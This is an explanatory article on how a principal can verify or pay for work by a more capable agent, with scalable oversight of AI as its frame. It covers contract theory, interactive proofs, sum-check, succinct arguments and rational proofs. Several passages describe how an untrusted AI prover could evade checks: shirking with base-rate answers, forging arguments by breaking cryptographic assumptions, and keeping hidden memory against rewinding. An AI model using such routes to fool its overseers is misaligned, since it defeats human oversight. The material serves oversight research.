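# Computational limits on a principal's ability to verify a more capable agent's work

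## Principals, agents and the cost of checking

In economics, a principal is someone who pays for work, and an agent is whoever does it. If the agent can compute or find out more than the principal can, she may be unable to tell whether the agent's work is good. Economists and computer scientists have learned a good deal about what such a principal can still verify, and what she can pay for without verifying it. AI safety researchers have drawn on these results since the late 2010s, because AI systems produce more and more work that people cannot practically check.

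*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a developer trains a large language model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and determine which laws the company has broken. The model outputs one bit per law, yes or no. To train it, somebody has to judge whether those bits are right, and the straightforward way is to have a legal expert read all the records too. The expert does all that reading to produce one training label (a single judgement from which the model learns), and training needs many labels. A "yes" can be easier to check than a "no", because the model can cite a page for the expert to read, whereas no single page shows that the company kept the law on all the others. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the same problem with a model that writes a long legal contract, every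 passage of which has to be right.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not check unaided with a reasonable amount of time and effort. Definitions differ in emphasis. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, about making good use of limited human oversight in training, and a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The supervisor can also be a weaker AI system, as in the description of the field in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

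### The hidden-action model

Contract theory, the branch of economics that deals with paying agents, starts from a milder difficulty than the one in the legal case. The principal cannot see what the agent does, but she does see the outcome. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model, which goes back to Holmström (1979) and Grossman and Hart (1983). The agent chooses one of n actions. Action i costs the agent cᵢ, and one action costs nothing, so the agent can always opt out. Action i leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ, and outcome j is worth rⱼ to the principal. Before the agent acts, the principal fixes a contract that pays tⱼ if outcome j occurs. The payment depends on the outcome because she never observes the action.

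Both parties care only about averages. The agent therefore compares actions by expected payment less cost,

Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ,

while the principal wants Σⱼ qᵢⱼ(rⱼ − tⱼ) to be as large as possible. A contract is incentive-compatible for an action when no other action would leave the agent better off. The contract has to overcome what economists call moral hazard: the principal enjoys the reward, the agent bears the cost, and she cannot see whether the agent bore it.

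A case with two actions shows the mechanism. The agent can make an effort, at a cost of 1, or make none, at no cost. Success brings the principal 10 and failure brings nothing. The chance of success is 0.8 with effort and 0.4 without. Suppose the principal pays the agent t for success and nothing for failure. The agent then earns 0.8t − 1 on average with effort and 0.4t without, so it chooses effort only if 0.4t is at least 1, or t is at least 2.5. (At exactly 2.5 the agent is indifferent, and by convention it does what suits the principal. Any higher payment would make it prefer effort.) At t = 2.5, the principal keeps 7.5 from each success and nets 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 on average. If she paid nothing, the agent would make no effort and she would net 0.4 × 10 = 4.

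The agent comes out ahead too, since its expected payment is 2 and its cost is 1. The principal cannot recover that surplus of 1, because the agent could have earned the same amount by idling and hoping for luck. She could recover it if she were allowed to impose fines. If she paid 1.5 for success and charged 1 for failure, the difference would still be 2.5, so effort would still be worthwhile, but the expected payment would fall to exactly 1 and she would net 7. Contract theorists usually rule out fines by assuming limited liability, under which payments can go only from principal to agent. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Contract Theory* that without this rule the principal could "sell the project to the agent", here for 7, and let the agent keep whatever the project brings. Incentives would then align perfectly, but the agent would carry all the risk, and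 the principal normally has more money to absorb losses.

The payment needed to induce effort depends heavily on how much the outcome reveals about the action. If idle work succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, effort is still worth having, since it adds 2 to the expected reward at a cost of 1. But the payment for success must now be 5, which leaves the principal 4 if she buys effort and 6 if she doesn't, so she won't buy it. In the limit, no payment is large enough. Hermalin and Katz proved in 1991, in a theorem that Dütting and colleagues restate, that a contract can induce an action if and only if no mixture of the agent's other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost.

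In the company records example, suppose the principal sees only the yes-or-no answer, and the AI knows how often companies break the law in question. The AI can answer "yes" at that rate without opening the file. Its answers would have the same distribution as if it had read the file, and they would take less work, so no payment based on the answer alone gives it a reason to read. Even a scoring rule, which pays for a stated probability according to what turns out to be true, requires someone to find out what is true. The standard model assumes an observable outcome, but in the legal case most of the effort goes into producing one.

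### Measures of difficulty

How much work it takes to produce such an outcome, and whether the agent can reduce that work, are questions for computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses arithmetic to illustrate the basic contrast between polynomial and exponential growth. Euclid's method for finding whether two numbers share a divisor greater than 1 needs a number of divisions roughly proportional to the number of digits. Factoring a number by trying every possible divisor takes a number of divisions proportional to the number itself, which doubles with each extra binary digit. A number with sixty binary digits can be larger than the age of the universe in seconds.

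An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, n. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. The definition allows even an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but Aaronson (2017) says in *P ?= NP* that such algorithms rarely arise, and that most of the problems in P that people care about take linear, quadratic or cubic time.

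NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The complexity theorist Fortnow gives the example of a host who wants to seat 60 guests at a round table so that all neighbours get on. There are about 10⁸⁰ arrangements, far too many to try one by one, but anyone given a plan can check it by looking at 60 pairs of neighbours. This is the best case for a weak principal, because the agent does the search and she can check the result without trusting the agent. How much real work resembles this case is in dispute. The definition also guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. If no acceptable plan exists, no one knows of a general way to prove it briefly, so the host may have no quick way to check that claim, like the legal expert who is told that the company broke no laws.

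Oracles and reductions make it possible to compare problems. An oracle is a device that answers questions of some kind in a single step and cannot be inspected. A reduction is a method for solving one problem using a solver for another. For example, an oracle might take a list of which pairs of guests get on and answer only whether an acceptable seating exists. If one does, the host can use the oracle to find it. She removes one friendly pair from the list and asks again. If the answer is still yes, she leaves the pair off, and if it is no, she puts the pair back. Once she has tried every pair, at most 1,770 of them, the pairs still on the list are the neighbours in a valid plan. Finding a plan therefore reduces to deciding whether one exists.

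A problem is NP-hard if an oracle for it would let us solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The seating problem is NP-hard, and so is 3SAT, which asks whether true/false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. No NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. These results concern the worst case, and heuristics solve many particular instances.

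Aaronson (2026) reported in October that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3SAT requires exponential time, with an algorithm that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. That is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial, so the status of NP-hardness is unchanged. The result also changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any formula a computer could store.

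Some problems appear to be harder than those in NP. #P (read "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as how many acceptable seating plans there are. One plan proves that the number is at least one. To prove that it is exactly 4,112 by listing plans, the agent would also have to show that it had missed none. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A standard example is deciding whether the first player in a game has a winning strategy. In one such game, two players take turns naming places from a given list. Each name must begin with the last letter of the one before, no name can be repeated, and a player who gets stuck loses. A computer can explore the possible games one at a time, reusing the same memory, but a strategy must contain a reply to everything the opponent might do, and written out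 in full it can be exponentially long. An agent that claims to know who wins has no known short written proof to give the principal.

All of these classes concern problems that a mathematician can specify completely. Whether a passage of a contract is correct is a different sort of question, and both Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues treat the human expert who answers it as an oracle. An oracle can also represent a database or the web. The work of checking then includes the number of questions put to the expert as well as computing time, and the only useful theorems are those that still hold when everyone can consult an arbitrary oracle, a property called relativization.

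### Three limits on computing power

Nothing in the two-action example is hard to compute. The principal sees whether the work succeeded, she finds the best contract by solving one inequality, and the agent compares only two options. Any one of these conditions can fail even if the other two hold.

In the case of the company records, the principal is unable to check the agent's work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states the resulting requirement that oversight stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning or computation she is assessing. The question is what the agent could supply besides the answer, or what a second agent could supply to challenge it, that would let her accept true answers and reject false ones with much less effort than doing the work would take.

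A principal who sees every outcome clearly may still be unable to compute the best contract, and better checking would not help. In the basic model, she can compute it. For each action, Dütting and colleagues solve a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that can be solved in polynomial time, to find the smallest expected payment that makes the agent choose that action. The principal then picks the action that leaves her the most. But if the job consists of 60 tasks, each of which the agent can do or skip, every combination counts as an action, so there are 2⁶⁰ linear programs to solve. She would need a shortcut, and if none exists, the question is how much she loses by settling for a simple contract, such as a fixed share of the proceeds.

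The agent's computing power is also limited. If it has to seat several thousand guests, the host can quickly check any plan and easily write a contract that pays for a valid one, but the agent may be unable to find a valid plan or to tell whether one exists. The 60 tasks raise the same problem, because the theory assumes that the agent picks the best of 2⁶⁰ possible actions. Dütting and colleagues suggest in the 2024 survey that programmed agents may come closer to perfect rationality than people do, which is plausible when there are few actions to choose from but less so when there are 2⁶⁰.

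Limits on an agent's computing power restrict its ability to cheat as well as its ability to do honest work. Chen and colleagues distinguish protocols that are secure against a cheating agent with unlimited computing power from those that are secure only against one confined to polynomial time. The second kind can require much less work from the principal, but its security typically depends on cryptographic assumptions that the agent cannot solve certain problems. Guan and colleagues doubt that relying on such assumptions is prudent when AI systems have begun to overturn long-standing conjectures about hardness. A protocol for a real AI system must therefore be feasible for an honest agent to follow and keep the principal safe even if a dishonest agent is stronger than she supposed. Computer scientists call a protocol doubly efficient when the honest agent's work is feasible and the principal's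 work is far less than the computation itself would take.

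## Checking one untrusted prover when the task is fully specified

An agent that has found 4,112 acceptable seating plans knows no short written proof that there are no others, but it can convince the host by answering her questions. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, introduced such interactive proofs in 1985. The principal (the verifier) exchanges messages with the agent (the prover), then accepts or rejects its claim. An interactive proof must have completeness, meaning an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and soundness, meaning no prover can get a false claim accepted except with a small probability.

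The verifier's questions have to be random. If the prover could predict them, it could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the transcript would be an ordinary written proof of the kind that defines NP.

### The sum-check protocol

In 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed how to prove a count in this way. For example, the prover might claim that exactly 4 of the 8 possible true/false settings of x, y and z make the formula "(x or y) and (not y or z)" true. The verifier could check this by trying all 8 settings, but with 60 variables she would have to try 2⁶⁰.

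The two parties first turn the formula into a polynomial. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, "not y or z" becomes 1 − y + yz, and "and" becomes multiplication:

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz).

The count is the sum of g over the eight combinations of 0 and 1. But g also has values at points with no logical meaning, such as x = 10, and the protocol depends on them. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 matters. (The modulus has to be a prime, and it has to be larger than 8 here so that two different counts can't have the same remainder.)

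In round 1, the prover keeps x as a variable, sums g over the four combinations of y and z, and sends the result, 2x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 3, add up to the claimed count of 4. She cannot tell whether 2x + 1 is the right polynomial, so she picks a random number between 0 and 100, say 10, and asks the prover to justify the value at x = 10, which is 21.

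In round 2, the prover sets x to 10, keeps y as a variable, sums over z, and sends the polynomial 9y² − 28y + 20. Its values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 1, which add up to 21 as they should. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, and finds that the polynomial equals 17 there.

In round 3, with x = 10 and y = 3, the prover sends 34 − 51z. The values at 0 and 1 are 34 and −17, which add up to 17. The verifier picks z = 20, where the value is −986, or 24 modulo 101. No variables are left, so she computes g(10, 3, 20) herself and gets (−17)(58) = −986. The values match, so she accepts.

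Suppose the prover claims that the count is 5. It can't send 2x + 1 in round 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it has to send another polynomial, such as 3x + 1, which passes the check. But two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at one point at most, and these two agree only at x = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has to defend another false claim. At x = 10, for example, its polynomial gives 31, while the true sum is 21. In round 2 the polynomials have degree 2 and can agree at two points at most, and in round 3 they can agree at one point at most. If the verifier never picks a point where the polynomials agree, the prover ends up with a false claim about the value of g at a single point, which the verifier detects by computing that value herself. She therefore accepts the false count with probability at most 1/101 + 2/101 + 1/101, or about 4%.

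These bounds are instances of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. A nonzero polynomial of total degree d evaluates to zero with probability at most d/p when each variable takes a random value from a field of p elements. Here, the lemma applies to the difference between the true polynomial and the false one. This is why the verifier samples from the whole field instead of using only 0s and 1s. Two formulas with 60 variables may disagree at only one of 2⁶⁰ settings, which she would almost never find by random sampling, but the corresponding polynomials disagree at almost every point when the field is large. With a prime near 2⁶¹ in place of 101, she would accept the false claim in the example less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts.

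The prover must send each polynomial before it learns the next random number. If it knew that the verifier would pick 10, it could send 87x + 60. Modulo 101, the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 5, as the false claim requires, but its value at 10 is 21, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly from there, and the verifier would never catch it. The verifier must also reject any polynomial of higher degree than g allows, since a prover allowed a high enough degree could match the true polynomial at nearly every point.

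### IP = PSPACE

With n variables, the verifier makes n of these short checks and evaluates g once. Shamir soon extended the method from counting to every problem in PSPACE. A statement such as "there is a move for me such that, whatever you reply, there is a move for me..." can also be turned into arithmetic. "Whatever you reply" becomes a product over the replies, and "there is a move" becomes the same expression as "or". Each product raises the degree, so the protocol needs extra steps to keep it low. An agent can then prove to a much weaker principal that the first player wins the place-name game, without writing out the strategy.

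Every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, has an interactive proof. No other problem does, because a computer with that much memory can explore all the possible conversations between verifier and prover one at a time and work out how well the best prover would do. The class of problems with interactive proofs, IP, is therefore exactly PSPACE.

The theorem guarantees soundness against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it also allows the honest prover unlimited power. In sum-check with 60 variables, the prover must add about 10¹⁸ values to produce its first message. An AI system that can't do that sum can't prove the count, even if it has guessed the right number. The theorem also doesn't help with a job that takes polynomial time, such as a long simulation. The verifier may use polynomial time too, so she could satisfy the definition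 by running the simulation herself.

### Doubly efficient proofs

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum dealt with both problems in *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles* (2008). They write the computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications with S gates in D layers. The prover runs the circuit and reports the output. Each layer has a low-degree polynomial that equals the gates' values at points made of 0s and 1s, just as g equals the formula's truth values at such points. Every gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below, so any value of a layer's polynomial is a sum of terms that involve the polynomial of the layer below. Sum-check reduces a claim about that sum to a claim about the lower layer's polynomial at random points. After D such reductions, the claim concerns only the input, and the verifier checks it by reading the input.

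The honest prover's work is polynomial in S, and later protocols reduced it to a constant multiple of S, which is roughly the work of evaluating the circuit directly. Up to logarithmic factors, the verifier's work grows with n + D, where n is the input length. For a circuit with a trillion gates (S), a thousand layers (D) and a million inputs (n), the verifier takes tens of millions of steps instead of a trillion. Soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

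The verifier saves a lot of work only if the circuit is shallow, meaning that most of the computation could run in parallel, as in multiplying large matrices. If each step depends on the one before, the circuit has about as many layers as steps and the verifier saves nothing, though Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum gave a different protocol in 2016 for long sequential computations that use little memory. The circuit's wiring must also be regular enough for a short program to describe it, or the verifier would have to read the whole circuit. Guan and colleagues point out that for general circuits the verifier can't avoid some of this reading, but needs to do it only once for many inputs.

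No protocol of this kind lets a fast verifier check a computation that needs a lot of memory. This follows from the argument that IP is contained in PSPACE. The best prover's chance of convincing the verifier can be computed using memory roughly proportional to the verifier's running time, so any computation that a fast verifier can check can also be run in little memory.

### Succinct arguments

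A principal can check far more if she is willing to assume that the prover cannot solve certain problems. Kilian showed how in 1992. He started from probabilistically checkable proofs, which are rewritten in a redundant form so that any false proof has errors throughout. A verifier who reads a few randomly chosen bits will probably find one. But such a proof is longer than the computation, which makes it too long for her to receive, and if she asks the prover for only the bits she wants, it can invent answers to suit her questions.

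Kilian's solution was to have the prover commit to the proof with a hash function, which compresses data of any length into a short fingerprint, typically of 256 bits. The prover hashes the proof in blocks, then repeatedly hashes the fingerprints in pairs until one is left, and sends that one to the verifier. She asks for particular bits only after she has received it. With each block the prover sends the fingerprints along the path to the top, about 30 of them if there are a billion blocks, and she checks that they lead to the one she already holds. To change a block afterwards, the prover would need two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Such pairs must exist, since there are more inputs than fingerprints, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one for a good hash function. Computer scientists call such a protocol an argument, and reserve "proof" for protocols that are sound even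 against a prover with unlimited computing power.

Micali then removed the need for interaction. The prover computes the verifier's random choices itself, by hashing everything it has written so far, and sends a single message that anyone can check later. But a dishonest prover can now try false transcripts in private until the hash produces questions that don't expose the lie. If each false transcript had a 4% chance of passing, as in the example above, the prover might succeed after about 25 attempts. Non-interactive protocols therefore need a much smaller error probability than interactive ones, in which the prover gets one attempt and the verifier sees it fail.

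Chen and colleagues trace today's SNARGs (succinct non-interactive arguments) and SNARKs, a stronger variety, back to Kilian and Micali. Blockchains use them so that every participant can check a computation that only one performed. SNARGs and SNARKs cover any statement in NP, which includes the result of any polynomial-time computation, regardless of its depth or memory use.

### When the prover may be able to break the cryptography

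Decades of failed attacks by experts are good evidence that an ordinary prover can't break a cryptographic assumption, but weaker evidence that an AI system can't, because it may be better at mathematics than those experts. If the assumption fails, the verifier gets no warning, because a forged argument passes the same check as an honest one.

Many SNARGs with very short proofs depend on elliptic curves. Points on such a curve can be added together, and it is easy to compute kP, the sum of k copies of a point P, even when k has 256 bits. Recovering k from P and kP is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The set-up step in these SNARGs publishes multiples of a point by secret numbers, so anyone who could solve the problem could recover the secrets and forge proofs of false statements. Much of the internet's security also depends on this problem being hard. In *What to Make of the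 NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, writes that the 256-bit curves P-256 and X25519 secure most web connections that have not yet moved to newer methods. Bitcoin's signatures also use a 256-bit curve.

For general curves, the best published attack used to take about 2^(b/2) steps for a b-bit curve, or 2¹²⁸ for P-256. On 28 October 2026, Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues at Bochum posted a faster algorithm, which builds on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its expected running time, as reported by kjfriedo in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item, is

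2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)).

This is barely subexponential. For b = 256 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 152 times an unknown constant, so the algorithm beats the old attack only if that constant is below about 0.84. The advantage grows extremely slowly, because the key length must go from 2⁸ to 2¹²⁸ bits for the divisor (log b)^(1/4) to double. The preprint does not estimate how much computation an attack on P-256 would take. A follow-up paper by Liu, Zhang and Ren achieves subexponential time without randomness, but Satoru Kanno (菅野) found in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* (2026) that at the size of P-256 a single step of their method would take far longer than the entire old attack.

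A more practical threat became public on 2 December, though most of the details are secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the companies have not named the algorithms.

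Valsorda infers from the NSA's list of algorithms to look out for that 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and would have produced a similar list. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, discusses a rumour that an attack on a b-bit curve now takes 2^(b/3) steps, or about 2⁸⁵ for a 256-bit curve, and estimates that such an attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion in energy.

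The clearest evidence about SNARGs concerns Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain. Users deposit coins and later withdraw them with a succinct argument that they made a deposit, without revealing which one. On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by such services, and urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). The foundation considered the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets safe.

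Unreleased models were involved in finding these weaknesses at both companies, and a principal supervising an AI system would need to check provers of that kind. She can avoid elliptic curves by choosing a SNARG built on hash functions alone, as Kilian's and Micali's were. But nobody has proved that finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is hard, and if P equalled NP it would be easy.

The software can fail even when the mathematics is sound. In *AI meets Cryptography 2* (2026), Chaliasos and Pham, who work for a security firm, report that their AI auditor found an error in OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. One of OpenVM's libraries accepted a number from the prover without checking that it was of the right kind. In programs that relied on the library, a dishonest prover could use this to make any equation of a certain type appear to hold. The error was not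 in the proving system itself, and OpenVM's developers have fixed it.

Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography by using the principal's control over the machine that runs the prover. Once the prover has computed its long proof, the verifier saves the prover's state, asks for one bit, restores the saved state and asks for the next. The prover can't adapt its answers because it has no memory of earlier questions, so the protocol doesn't need a hash tree. It is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, provided the prover can't store information anywhere that the verifier doesn't reset. When the researchers converted Flock, a recent hash-based SNARG, into this kind of protocol, the prover ran about twice as fast, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest computation. However, they assumed that saving and restoring the state added no overhead, which would not be true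 of a large AI model.

### A written-out program and a known input

All these methods need a computation that someone has written out in full. Chen and colleagues give a Turing machine as an example of what the classical results require. In sum-check, the verifier must evaluate g at a point such as (10, 3, 20), which she can do because she has the formula. A legal expert can judge whether a passage is correct, but cannot say what the judgement would be if "true" were replaced by 10, so the method fails when part of the computation is an oracle, such as the expert's judgement.

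A neural network is a fully specified program, so an agent can prove that a model with particular weights answered "no" when given the company's records. Such a proof would stop the agent from secretly substituting a cheaper model. It would not show that the company had obeyed the law, because nobody has written a program that defines a correct answer.

The verifier also has to know the input. In the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, her last step is to check the prover's final claim against the input, and in a succinct argument she needs at least a fingerprint of the input from a source she trusts. If the agent gathered the records that make up the input, it could leave out incriminating pages and still give a valid proof about the rest.

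## Paying an agent so that the true answer earns most

The protocols in the last section protect the principal from a prover that will do anything to get a false claim accepted. An agent that only wants to be paid is easier to deal with. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) showed that the principal can ask such an agent for an answer without a proof, run one small random test, and set the payment so that the agent earns most on average by telling the truth. She never finds out whether the answer is correct, but she relies on it because the agent would have expected to earn less by giving any other answer.

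### The Brier rule

The payment is a scoring rule, a formula for getting honest forecasts from experts. For example, a forecaster states a probability p that it will rain tomorrow, and the payment depends on p and on whether it rains. A rule that pays p if it rains and 1 − p if it doesn't encourages exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% would earn 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating one's true belief earns more on average than stating anything else.

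Brier's rule is strictly proper. In the form that Azar and Micali use, it pays twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities, plus 1. For a yes-or-no event, with b = 1 if the event happens and b = 0 if it doesn't, this simplifies to

2 − 2(b − p)².

A forecaster who states 70% therefore gets 1.82 if it rains and 1.02 if it stays dry. If the true probability is q, the average of (b − p)² is

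q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

so the average payment is

2 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

Only the last term depends on p, so stating p when the truth is q reduces the forecaster's average payment by 2(p − q)², which is zero when p = q.

Many other rules are strictly proper. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the online textbook chapter *Scoring Rules* notes that machine learning often uses it as the "log loss". But the sum a forecaster owes under this rule grows without limit as the probability they gave to the actual outcome approaches zero. Brier payments for a yes-or-no event lie between 0 and 2, which suits a principal who has a fixed budget and cannot impose fines.

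### Buying a count with one test

Suppose the principal wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ true/false assignments to n variables satisfy a formula. The agent states a number y. The principal then picks one assignment at random, evaluates the formula on it, and pays by Brier's rule, with p = y/2ⁿ as the forecast and the formula's value as the outcome b. The probability that b = 1 is exactly the true count divided by 2ⁿ, so the agent earns most on average by stating the true count.

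The formula "(x or y) and (not y or z)" is satisfied by 4 of the 8 possible assignments. An agent that answers 4 gets 1.5 whether or not the randomly chosen assignment satisfies the formula. An agent that answers 5 gets about 1.72 if it does and 1.22 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.47. The false answer therefore earns more than the true one half the time. The principal can't detect the lie from the test, because either result is possible whether the count is 4 or 5.

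The sum-check protocol had to evaluate a polynomial over a large field because a random assignment of 0s and 1s would almost never reveal a small error in a count. Here a random assignment is enough, because it only has to affect the agent's average payment.

### What a principal can buy

Every problem in #P reduces to counting satisfying assignments, so the scheme covers all of #P with a single message from the agent. The principal's work is proportional to the length of the formula. Azar and Micali show that ordinary one-message proofs can't cover all of #P unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes built on NP, collapses to a fixed level, which few complexity theorists expect. The scheme needs the random test because, if the payment were a fixed function of the problem and the answer, one message would be enough only for optimisation problems in which the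 principal can easily score any proposed solution.

With more rounds, the principal can get answers to harder problems. Protocols with a constant number of rounds cover the counting hierarchy, which consists of counting problems where what gets counted may depend on the answer to another count, and so on to a fixed depth. The principal picks a random item from the outer count, asks the agent for the inner count that item depends on, and then asks for the outer count. The agent might lie about the inner count to earn more on the outer one, so Azar and Micali make the later payments so small that their total is less than the smallest loss from an earlier lie. With 20 variables, each payment has to be about a trillionth of the one before.

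If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the input length, the limit is PSPACE, the same as for interactive proofs. The principal can reach this limit by running an interactive proof and paying the agent 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails.

These theorems allow the agent unlimited computing power. Guo, Hubacek and colleagues (2015), in *Rational Sumchecks*, study a more realistic case in which the agent works in polynomial time and the principal in sublinear time, so she doesn't read the whole input. They call such a scheme a rational argument. They start from the final step of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol, in which the verifier checks a claim against the entire input. The claim concerns a weighted sum over the input's entries, so the principal can pay the agent for the sum instead of computing it herself. The agent states the sum, she looks at one random entry,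 and she pays by a version of Brier's rule, or pays nothing if any earlier check failed.

Guo and colleagues applied this to a later protocol that covers all polynomial-time computations and obtained a single-round scheme for every problem in P. The principal's time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. To fit the conversation into one round, she encrypts her questions so that the agent can answer them without reading them, which makes the scheme depend on a cryptographic assumption.

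### When computing has a cost

In *Computational principal-agent problems*, Azar and Micali (2018) say that computing is free for both parties in their original model, although the principal can do only a limited amount of it. If the agent has to pay for its computing, the counting scheme fails.

With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 assignments. An agent whose count is wrong by one loses 2/2⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹², while an honest count earns between 1.5 and 2. Suppose the agent tests only 1,000 random assignments and reports the proportion that satisfy the formula. The average squared error of this estimate is q(1 − q)/1,000, which is at most 0.00025, so the agent loses at most 0.0005 on average. It does about a thousandth of the work and keeps more than 99.9% of the payment. The principal gets an estimate she could have made herself by testing 1,000 assignments.

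Guo and colleagues measure this weakness by the reward gap, which is the least an agent loses on average by always giving a wrong answer, as a fraction of the largest possible payment. They require the gap to shrink no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The counting scheme fails this requirement because its gap is 1/2²ⁿ. A scheme that meets the requirement can still have a very small gap. In their method for buying the sum of a million whole numbers below 101, the guaranteed gap is about 10⁻¹⁶.

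The principal can also multiply all the payments by a constant. *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015) points out that honest work becomes the most profitable choice once the multiplied loss from a wrong answer exceeds the cost of computing the right one. In the 20-variable case, suppose an agent has tested all but one of the assignments and guesses the result of the last. If about half of the assignments satisfy the formula, it will guess wrong half the time and lose about 10⁻¹² units of payment on average. To make the last test worthwhile, one unit must be worth the cost of about 10¹² tests. The principal pays about 1.5 units, or roughly 1.5 million times the cost of the entire count.

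### Schemes with a larger gap

The gap doesn't have to be small. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) gives a simple scheme for problems in NP, such as whether an acceptable seating plan exists. If the agent answers "no", the principal pays 1/2 without asking for proof. If it answers "yes", it must supply a plan, and she pays 1 if the plan is valid and nothing if it isn't. Either wrong answer costs the agent 1/2. The principal therefore learns when no acceptable plan exists, even though there is no known short proof of that.

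But this gap is between a right answer and a wrong one on the same guest list, and an agent that hasn't done the search doesn't know which is which. Suppose only 1% of guest lists have an acceptable plan. An agent that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time and loses only 0.005 per list on average. If searching costs more than that, the agent will not search. To rule this out, the principal has to set the payments according to how often an agent that doesn't search would be wrong, which she may not know.

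Chen, McCauley and Singh also considered a principal who gets a single message from the agent and whose memory and supply of random bits are only logarithmic in the input's length. They found that a gap of about 1/g is possible for exactly those problems that can be solved in polynomial time by putting about g questions to an NP oracle, all at once. The agent answers every question and the principal pays the average of the individual payments, so one wrong answer among g lowers the agent's payment by about 1/g. A principal who works in logarithmic time is worse off because she can't read the whole input, and all the schemes known for her in 2018 had gaps that shrank as the input grew.

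For counting, the principal can create a large gap between the expected payments for true and false answers by returning to the sum-check protocol and paying 1 if the agent passes and 0 if it fails. In the three-variable example, a false count passes at most 4% of the time, so lying lowers the agent's expected payment by at least 0.96. This requires one round of conversation per variable instead of a single message.

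The principal can also shorten the conversation by hiring a second agent. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) considers a team of agents that can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. The principal cross-checks their answers and pays the team as a whole. Two agents and three messages (an answer, a question and a reply) are enough for every problem that a larger team could handle with the same kind of gap. Even with a gap that doesn't shrink as the input grows, these problems include all of NEXP, the class in which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long, and the corresponding "no" answers. Claims about counts are well within NEXP.

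In one cross-check from their 2018 paper, the first agent supplies the few parts of a very long transcript that the principal needs to read. She then asks the second agent for one randomly chosen part, and if the two versions differ, the team gets the lowest possible payment. The second agent prevents the team from adapting the transcript to her questions, because it doesn't know what she asked the first. If every agent could see all the messages, the team would be no more useful than a single agent.

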